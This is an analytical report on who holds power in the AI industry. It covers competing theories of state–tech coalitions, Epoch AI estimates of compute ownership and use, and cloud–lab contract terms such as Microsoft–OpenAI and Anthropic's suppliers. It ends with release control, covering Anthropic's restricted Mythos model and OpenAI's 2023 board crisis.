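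In *Silicon Empires*, Srnicek (2025) describes a similar idea, "control without ownership". *AI interregnum*, Čerkez's review of the book, gives the example of a large company that hires away a start-up's staff without buying the start-up. The company gets the people and their knowledge, and avoids the attention of regulators. Burnham also put control of access above legal title.

Rikap counts the US government as the companies' partner in one ruling coalition, though the partners are "frenemies" who also take power from each other. To explain how they can fight and both gain, she uses a distinction that the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi took from Talcott Parsons. Distributive power is zero-sum, while collective power grows when parties cooperate and so become stronger against third parties or over nature.

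Her report has examples of both. In June 2026 President Trump threatened the European Union with 100% tariffs if it agreed on a common digital tax. The threat protected American companies and put pressure on Europe, so the government and the companies both stood to gain at Europe's expense. Inside the coalition, Nvidia has to pay the government 25% on its Chinese sales of the H200 chip, and Amazon accepted a $1 billion penalty for misleading people into subscribing to Prime. The government, in turn, loses by becoming dependent on technology it does not understand.

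Pentagon money can hardly be holding the coalition together. According to Common Wealth, Microsoft's active Defense Department contracts in fiscal year 2025 totaled just over $1.5 billion. That is about half a percent of its 2024 revenue, and Google's contracts totaled only $18 million. Rikap infers that cloud companies want political returns, such as lenient rules at home and help against regulators abroad. As evidence, she cites a temporary 71% discount that Google gave the US government. But the discount could equally be an ordinary way to win a customer who will later find it hard to leave.

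Rikap's conclusion goes further than her evidence. In the mid-1960s the US government paid for two-thirds of the research done by electrical equipment companies. She argues that the roles have since reversed, so that a few giants govern the United States and do not need it for their business. Yet she also reports that these companies need electricity, whose supply the government can help or hinder, and that they want its protection abroad. She interprets the June 2026 order against Anthropic both as a use of American technology against foreigners and as the government asserting its power within the coalition. Both interpretations may be right, but the theory does not predict which partner will win a dispute.

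### Data centres that cannot move

Tan and Thelen attribute the alliance to the companies' physical assets. Older platform companies such as Uber owned few of these, so they could shift operations to places with lower taxes or laxer rules, but a cloud company cannot move a data centre that way. In 2022 Amazon spent $11.8 billion on five data centres in Oregon. A company with that much invested in one place has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government there.

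The state needs the cloud companies too. Federal agencies and the military rely on their services, and both American parties want to beat China in AI. Tan and Thelen call the result a "techno-nationalist alliance", in which the government makes it easier to build data centres at home and uses export controls and sanctions to hold back competitors abroad. They cite Microsoft as a sign of the change. After decades of trying to become a global company, it pulled its AI research out of China and cut off services to Chinese universities.

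The timing only loosely fits Tan and Thelen's argument that fixed assets help explain why big technology companies courted the government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already building data centres on a large scale during Trump's first term, when the heads of big technology companies still criticised him openly. But the three companies have spent far more since, and Tan and Thelen also cite fear of reprisal and discontent with the Biden administration as causes. Comparing companies with and without data centres would be a better test. If companies without them, such as Uber and Airbnb, courted the government just as eagerly, data centres would explain little of this behaviour.

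Fixed assets also weaken a cloud company less than they seem to, because it can still put its next project in another country, like the investors in Block's theory. Rikap thinks that building abroad makes these companies less reliant on Washington's political support. By Tan and Thelen's reasoning, every new site gives another government leverage over the company. Both claims can be true, because a company can depend less on any one government while having to please more of them.

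According to Tan and Thelen, cloud companies dominate the firms that make their server racks but not every other firm in the industry. Microsoft depends on Nvidia more than the reverse, because many other buyers want Nvidia's chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta and several chip makers formed a consortium to set a standard for connecting AI chips and deliberately left Nvidia out. The most advanced software partners, including OpenAI, can sometimes dictate terms to the company that hosts them. Rikap's three rulers therefore cannot fully control some of their suppliers and some of the software companies they host.

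Weymouth, in *Digital Disintegration*, gives states a more active part. He sees export controls, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms as states' attempts to assert control over AI in response to the power of private companies. Some of the measures that fit Weymouth's contest between states and companies also fit Tan and Thelen's alliance. A ban on selling advanced chips to China hurts Nvidia but helps American companies that compete with Chinese ones, so it can look like a contest or an alliance depending on the company.

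### Factions within the industry

Srnicek sorts companies by how they try to capture the value of AI. Amazon follows an infrastructure strategy of collecting rent from as many users of its data centres as it can. OpenAI's frontier strategy is to build the most advanced general-purpose models and use them to attract a large number of users. Google follows a conglomerate strategy of supplying AI tools tailored to particular industries. Meta exemplifies the open strategy because it has released models that others can download and adapt. Most companies combine several of these strategies, as Čerkez notes, so the scheme sorts lines of business better than whole companies.

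For years Silicon Valley and Washington agreed on free trade and the free flow of data, an arrangement Srnicek calls the Silicon Valley Consensus. According to Public Seminar's review of his book, he thinks the consensus broke up because the AI build-out needs land, water, minerals and energy on a scale that companies can get only with the help of a willing state. In his view, companies have therefore come to accept a government that intervenes openly in the economy.

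Nvidia and Amazon do business across the world and want the US government to allow fairly open trade. OpenAI, Palantir and other companies that Srnicek groups as start-ups have tied their prospects to a nationalist vision of technology and want the government to restrict foreign access to American hardware. Srnicek uses this split to explain a policy that otherwise looks erratic. The second Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, reversed the ban, and then also allowed sales of the more advanced H200.

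Some of the smaller companies also compete with the larger ones for public money. Čerkez mentions the defence company Anduril, which replaced Microsoft on a $22 billion augmented-reality programme for the US military. State contracts matter more to a company of that size, so it has a stronger interest in protectionism.

Microsoft's retreat from China doesn't fit this account well, because a company with cloud services to sell should have wanted to stay. Political pressure may have driven it out, in which case it still had the preferences Srnicek's theory predicts. Common Wealth offers some support for the split. Rikap finds that the giants can now soften their talk of a Chinese threat because they see China as a vast market, while unprofitable start-ups have less reason to do so because China also makes their only product.

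The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* warns that talk of empire, like talk of techno-feudalism, can turn into polemic. Srnicek's title is open to this criticism, but his account of factions can be checked against the record of which export rules companies lobby for. According to Public Seminar, he thinks the bond between technology companies and the state is fragile and perhaps temporary, whereas Tan and Thelen think the bond they describe could last.

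### Networks and two-way relations

Sorting people by company leaves out someone like Peter Thiel, who backed OpenAI and built the data company Palantir but runs neither a cloud company nor a frontier lab. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) classifies such people by their connections. It borrows from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire and distinguished "programmers", who set a network's goals, from "switchers", who connect it to other networks, for example by linking media owners with politicians.

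Vertesi and colleagues call the people, companies and even machinery at the centre of today's network "AI brokers". Brokers do best in a new market, when nobody is sure how it will work, because they can determine who supplies whom and where the money goes. In this account, the state is weak. Brokers face little regulatory oversight, and technology oligarchs are rebuilding the state to suit themselves.

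Much of the paper concerns five "decoys", debates that draw attention away from these connections. They include arguments over what AI is, safety and regulation, and the paper holds that even critics strengthen the industry by joining in. Dahl's complaint about theories that nobody can disprove applies here, because treating a fight over safety rules as a distraction rules it out as evidence that someone outside the network has power. The claim about weak oversight also dates from April 2026, two months before the order against Anthropic. Although an emergency order is not steady supervision, it is hard to call a government powerless if it can enforce one.

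Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, also describe overlapping networks of investors, founders and the public bodies that buy from them. They argue that people in these networks oppose democratic control over government rather than government itself. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed that freedom and democracy were compatible, yet Palantir has a contract with Britain's National Health Service that was initially worth £330 million. Gane and Burrows trace this outlook to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that advises the rich on escaping the nation-state. They say they are documenting shared ideas and have not shown that the ideas caused anything.

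Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, classify actions instead of people. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable the other, and they object to accounts in which the two are always adversaries. Their framework has four parts, shown here with some of their examples.

| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
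|---|---|---|
| State acts on companies | Subsidies, research funding, priority access to chips and energy | Antitrust cases, fines, export controls, compulsory audits |
| Companies act on the state | Surveillance tools, military technology, economic growth | Threats to relocate, lobbying, models that officials cannot inspect |

The framework is useful for keeping a tally, and it allows the same company to be a state's ally at one time and its opponent at another. But it treats AI companies as one side, so a chip ban that hurts Nvidia and helps its American customers fits two categories at once. It also has no place for third parties, who are central to Rikap's idea of collective power. When Washington threatens Europe with tariffs, the framework counts the help to American companies but not Europe's losses. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they look mainly at great powers and that it is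 often impossible to tell whether a company means to weaken a state.

### Four people under seven schemes

The table applies each scheme to the chief executive of a hyperscaler, the head of an independent frontier lab, the head of a company that designs AI chips, and a senior defence official. Several of these writers do not discuss all four, so some entries extend their reasoning.

| Scheme | Hyperscaler chief | Lab chief | Chip designer | Defence official |
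|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wark | Vectoralist, through networks and data | Vectoralist, through model weights | Vectoralist, through patents | Enforcer of property in information |
| Varoufakis | Cloudalist, but an ordinary capitalist when renting out servers | Ordinary capitalist while selling subscriptions | Ordinary capitalist who sells machines | Official of a state that cloudalists are absorbing |
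| Rikap | Ruler | Head of a satellite of the cloud giants | Member of Big Tech, below the cloud giants | Coalition partner who is losing ground |
| Tan and Thelen | Centre of the alliance, with assets that cannot move | Partner, sometimes strong enough to dictate terms | Supplier whom the cloud companies need | Ally and dependent customer |
| Srnicek | Infrastructure faction, for open trade | Start-up faction, for limits on China | Infrastructure faction, for open trade | Someone both factions must win over |
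| Vertesi and colleagues | AI broker | AI broker | AI broker | Weak overseer or helpful supporter |
| Singh and Reuel | Company side | Company side | Company side | State side |

The schemes disagree most about how to classify the head of an AI lab. Wark would put them in the ruling class because they control the weights, while Rikap sees them as dependent on a cloud giant for funding and computers. Tan and Thelen allow for either, depending on how good the lab's models are. The dispute is partly about facts, because a lab that can quickly find chips elsewhere doesn't depend on any one cloud giant.

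Writers also disagree about where to place Nvidia, which designs chips. Rikap and Varoufakis reserve the top place for companies that run clouds or platforms, although Nvidia can make the largest of them wait for chips. Wark's scheme ranks Nvidia's chief executive alongside the heads of those companies. It would class the engineers who design the chips as hackers, on the losing side, a distinction that schemes covering only companies cannot make.

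None of the seven gives defence officials the most power. Rikap comes closest to describing a contest between equals, but predicts that the state will lose it. Srnicek gives officials more weight because rival factions need their help and officials can choose which to support. If he is right, the state should find a united industry much harder to overrule than a divided one.

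## Who owns the compute, and what does ownership let them do?

The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Rikap thinks renting makes a lab a satellite of the company it rents from, but Tan and Thelen allow that a strong lab can dictate terms. Which of these happens depends on what a data centre's owner can make a lab do and how easily the lab can leave.

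### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare how many simple calculations per second a chip can do at its peak with the same figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. By that measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100s. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and software.

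Google owns the most compute, around 5 million H100-equivalents or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, which Google designs itself, account for almost 4 million of those. The other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

Chip companies rarely disclose who bought what, so Epoch AI estimates total sales from the sellers' reported revenue and then divides the chips among the buyers. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts' figures help divide that half. Through 2024, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of the revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. Epoch then compares the result with each company's capital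 spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%.

Every company's figure involves this kind of guesswork, and Epoch has especially little evidence for Oracle's. The combined 71% is more reliable than the individual figures because Nvidia discloses what its biggest customers buy as a group, and Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design.

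These shares are for the end of 2025, still the latest date available, because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 as not yet final. They may already be out of date. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the chips sold during 2026 would have more computing power than all the chips counted at the end of 2025.

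### Who uses them

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published by Epoch in September 2026, estimates the total compute five labs use for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is the lab formerly called xAI, now part of SpaceX, and CoreWeave specialises in renting out AI chips. The fourth column shows each estimate divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly the amount of compute running worldwide at the time.

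| Lab | In use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of running compute | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | SpaceX |

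OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer estimates because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can only guess how the parent companies divide their chips between their AI labs and other uses.

The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, which would put the labs' share of the world's compute at 31%, but newly sold chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows three months for installation, which leaves about 16 million in operation and raises the share to 38%. A six-month delay would leave 12 million and raise it to 51%. The fairest single figure is 38%, because the estimates of use cover working chips. Adding up the low ends of the five ranges gives 27%, and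 the high ends 55%, but the share would be that low or that high only if all five estimates were wrong in the same direction.

The most famous users of AI compute probably use less than half of it. The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, image generators, robotics and the systems that choose what people see online. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented in total, and used a good part of them to pick videos and advertisements. Owning that many chips has not given Meta the leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic used 18% of the world's running compute while owning hardly any of it. Renting spares them the cost of building, but the owners can refuse them machines.

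### What a landlord can demand

Much of what outsiders know about the terms of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about theirs. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They redacted trade secrets, often did not name the company concerned, and had no internal documents from after September 2024. The report is therefore better evidence of what kinds of control exist than of which companies still have them.

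The most obvious power compute owners have is deciding who gets to use it. Google told investors that just over half of its machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's own models for companies. DeepMind has to share the rest with search and advertising. An owner can also limit an outside customer without breaking any contract by declining to add capacity. In an October 2024 article cited by FTC staff, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders said Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. A lab looking for chips elsewhere in 2026 would have found them expensive, since Epoch reports that hourly prices had risen by about 30% by May.

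Cloud companies can also use discounts to make it cheaper for labs to stay. The FTC staff found that some discounts for partner labs were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI machines to customers who committed for three years. The staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good prices, so the labs may have received the discounts because of their size, not their partnerships. Either way, a lab that has budgeted around a discount risks losing it when the contract comes up for renewal.

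Some contracts governed what a lab could do with its own models. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model before its cloud partner had it, or keep a noticeably better one for its own customers. Deployers normally decide when to release a model, so this contract gave the compute owner part of the deployer's power. Hosting also gives the owner control of the machines. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs the hardware, and OpenAI has no operational control over it.

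A compute owner that buys shares in a lab gets a claim on its profits and sometimes early knowledge of its decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and at least one partnership entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. The labs also promised to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, so that money returned to the investor. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams decided on the investment and the cloud contract. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked, and one company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

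A cloud provider that builds its own models can also learn from the AI developer it hosts. FTC staff found that one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and that at least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. Another received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was asked what would happen if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said, adding that Microsoft had the rights to carry on. That was partly bravado, but Microsoft was better placed than OpenAI to survive a split.

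### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft initially put Microsoft in a very strong position. In July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and make Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider" (OpenAI, 2019). By 2020 Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone that it ranked among the five largest publicly known. The two companies confirmed the exclusive arrangement in 2023 and have loosened it three times since. The contracts are private, so the table follows the companies' announcements. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined level of ability that OpenAI was founded to reach.

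| Terms of | Where OpenAI may get compute | Where customers may buy its models | What Microsoft receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | API on Azure only | Use of OpenAI's technology and a share of revenue until 2030 |
| October 2025 | Anywhere, but OpenAI will buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | API on Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | A stake of about 27%, and rights to models and products until 2032 |
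| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Azure as the primary cloud | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first | The same rights, no longer exclusive, and a capped share of revenue until 2030 |

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, which implies that it could have refused. GeekWire reported that the change allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a data-centre project with an announced budget of $500 billion.

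Microsoft got good terms for its next concession. It supported OpenAI's plan to reorganise as a for-profit company and, under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) published that October, gave up its right of first refusal. The agreement left it with shares worth about $135 billion, the $250 billion order and two more years of rights to OpenAI's models. It also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI. By June 2026 Microsoft was developing its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

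The October terms also permitted OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. This shows that a compute contract can give an outside company a say in release decisions that one would expect a lab to make by itself.

Under the current terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, rival clouds can sell OpenAI's products. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reports that OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but now only up to a total that the companies did not disclose. Under the earlier terms, those payments would have ended once a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses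 the company for its customers, reports that the current terms drop this clause.

Over seven years, Microsoft gave up most of its power over where OpenAI's models run but kept a large claim on what they earn. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's computing needs grew too fast for one supplier to meet easily, which made exclusivity less valuable to Microsoft. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

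### Anthropic's landlords

By January 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion. Anthropic had publicly committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, so Google stood to receive more in cloud fees than it had invested. Both reportedly hold non-voting shares, so by Means's test neither controls Anthropic.

Amazon's influence comes more from its machines. At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, roughly two-fifths of all the compute the lab used. The campus runs on Trainium, a chip that Amazon designs and Anthropic's engineers help improve. Amazon benefits from this arrangement because it needs a demanding customer to show that its chips can replace Nvidia's. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company valued its partnership because the arrangement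 stopped a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips.

Anthropic has spread its risk by using Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips. In April 2026 it signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. If one cloud provider became difficult to work with, Anthropic could move some of its work elsewhere, though probably not all of it when compute is scarce. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, which would make it a compute owner itself.

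SpaceX, which owns the competing lab xAI, is Anthropic's most unusual compute supplier. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent lab that owned most of its compute. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

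Money is one reason for SpaceX to rent computing power to a competitor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips. Anthropic's rent of $15 billion a year could cover that cost very quickly. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because SpaceX has added chips since then and the rent also covers part of a second site and presumably the electricity. SpaceX also remained a competitor, as it planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price, as one would expect of a lab that needs chips immediately and can find few available.

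The deal complicates both Varoufakis's and Rikap's schemes. SpaceX is not one of Rikap's three rulers, yet it could charge a leading lab a very high rent. At least for Colossus 1, SpaceX's interest in renting out compute also outweighed its interest in competing with the lab.

### What owners cannot do

A long contract protects the customer as well as the owner of the compute. OpenAI's $250 billion order gives Microsoft years of income, but Microsoft presumably has to deliver the capacity and cannot easily switch it to a better-paying customer. It is also hard for a lab to change providers. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, do not run on other companies' chips, and when the FTC staff wrote their report, customers could use Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's chips only by renting them from those companies. A lab that has tuned its models to one of these chips faces months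 of work if it moves. This gives the owner more bargaining power when the contract is renewed, but does not let it change the price before then.

The more serious weakness is that a few customers bring in so much of the revenue. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its annual filing, as reported in Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI still owed $6 billion at the end of that year. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026). One year's revenue from OpenAI was therefore about twice what Microsoft had paid in since 2019. Microsoft does not disclose how much of that revenue is profit.

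Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is growing. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had brought Microsoft $10 billion in a single quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business is around 70%, according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings reported by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft could hurt OpenAI badly by cutting it off, but it would have to justify to shareholders the loss of about a tenth of its revenue.

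One cloud company told the FTC that if its partner lab ran out of money, it would resell the machines or use them itself. That plan works if one lab fails while others are still short of chips. If the lab failed because demand for AI had collapsed, other customers would be cutting back too.

Epoch gives an illustration of how concentrated the market could become. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share after *t* years is then

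share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

which comes to about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Nobody should take this as a forecast, because the labs could not keep growing faster than the stock once they were using most of it. But even part of this growth would leave the owners with fewer alternatives to their two largest tenants.

Owners also depend on whoever finances the buildings. In June 2026, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to borrow, draw on its savings or bring in partners. Outside investors share ownership of some of SpaceXAI's data centres and will share ownership of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch credits all such compute to the technology company, so its 71% figure includes machines that outside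 investors partly own.

An investor in a data centre probably has little influence over whose models run there as long as the owner pays its debts. If the owner defaults, lenders who hold chips as collateral can claim them. Lenders have more power over the next data centre than over existing ones, because they can refuse to finance it. This is Block's investor veto at the scale of a single company, and a lender deciding whether to use it will want to know whether OpenAI or Anthropic can pay the rent.

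The hyperscalers' spending is limited by the supply of chips, most of which they buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to a summary of Epoch's data, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). That is less than its share of accelerator sales in Akimitsu's figures, probably because Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design. Nvidia also needs its big customers, as the top five bring in slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue, and all of them would like to pay it less. But its other customers accounted for most of its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and with other buyers waiting, Nvidia can risk disappointing any one customer.

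Google has gone furthest in making itself independent of Nvidia, but it has not succeeded. One industry analyst cited by Epoch claims that a shortage of Google's own chips, called TPUs, has forced it to buy Nvidia's in large quantities. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on manufacturers such as TSMC to make them. Since TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, a hyperscaler that replaces Nvidia's design with its own will almost certainly still have to wait for capacity at the same factories.

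## Who decides how a model is released and used?

The lab that trains a model normally decides who may use it and on what terms, even when the model runs on another company's chips. The lab chooses the customers, sets the price, writes the usage rules, and trains the model to refuse some requests or adds filters to block them. It can also withdraw the model, unless it has published the weights. A compute owner can bargain for a share in these decisions, as Microsoft did with OpenAI, but the lab still makes most of them. In 2026 Anthropic used nearly all of these powers on one family of models.

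### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared a rise in large AI-driven cyberattacks that year.

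Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence, and called the programme Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, Apple, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

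Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate scheme, but everyone else had to wait for an invitation. A blogger at the AI vendor WaveSpeed who looked for a sign-up page found a line in Anthropic's documentation confirming that there was none.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It explained its criteria in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that a successful attack on each partner's code "could be catastrophic" and estimating that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet its security requirements. These criteria are sensible for protecting many people quickly, but Anthropic wrote them, estimated the numbers and chose the partners. Although it consulted US officials, existing partners and software maintainers, a hospital or a foreign ministry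 that ran the same flawed software had no right to be considered. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

Five of the eleven launch partners (Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Most of them would be on any list of companies whose code runs the world's computers, so their inclusion was not necessarily a favour to suppliers. The three big cloud companies hosted Mythos Preview on their own machines but could offer it only to customers whom Anthropic had admitted.

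A less flattering explanation for the restriction is that Anthropic was short of chips and had reason to ration an expensive model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Anthropic could have had both motives, but it would hardly have given away $100 million of compute if it had only wanted to save it.

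Anthropic also decided when to relax the restriction. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Yet by the time the US government's order on foreign nationals arrived later that month, Anthropic already had customers for Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant for wider release. The new safeguards may well have been good enough, but Anthropic judged them itself and stood to earn money from the release.

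The two product lines now differ mainly in their filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit its answers in risky areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%, so most customers lose very little. Anthropic can loosen or tighten such filters for a particular customer without any new training. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the Preview's price.

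Anthropic did not say in either announcement who picked the partners. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the usual chain of command, in which shareholders and a trust elect the board, the board supervises the executives, and executives and staff decide how to build, price and moderate the model. In practice, a board may not be able to overrule the executives, and the best-known test of this took place at OpenAI.

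### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Safety concerns reportedly played a part (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

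Nobody seriously disputed the OpenAI board's right to fire Altman. But the board could not make the staff stay, and without them it would have controlled little more than some contracts and a set of model weights. The investors wanted Altman back but had no vote. Microsoft had no vote either, but it was willing to hire the whole workforce and, as Nadella pointed out at the time, already had the computing power and the rights to continue the work. The employees' threat to leave would have been much weaker if their only alternative had been a start-up without chips.

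Means's test of control is the power to choose the board. By that test, the nonprofit's directors controlled OpenAI on 17 November but had lost control by the 22nd to a chief executive with no direct stake in the company. The main investors and the chief executive were on the same side, so the episode does not show whether owners or managers would win if they disagreed. It does show that a board without the support of investors or staff can lose to people who have no formal power over it.

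Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue, in work summarised by Gioino, that guardians of a company's mission can hurt investors and still bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They compare OpenAI's board with the independent directors whom Unilever accepted when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights. At OpenAI, the directors who worried about safety lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left.

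The argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and the third is Anthropic. OpenAI's directors also gave the public and the staff almost no explanation. A board that had explained its decision, or had found a successor the employees respected, might have kept control.

### Who elects the directors now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. On paper, this gives the Foundation more control over releases than any other outside body has at a frontier lab. Fried doubts that it amounts to much, because Altman selected the current board and nearly all the Foundation's directors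 also sit on it. These directors are supervising themselves, and people in that position seldom use a veto. Fried also expects that if investors dislike the structure, OpenAI may ask the state attorneys general who approved it for changes.

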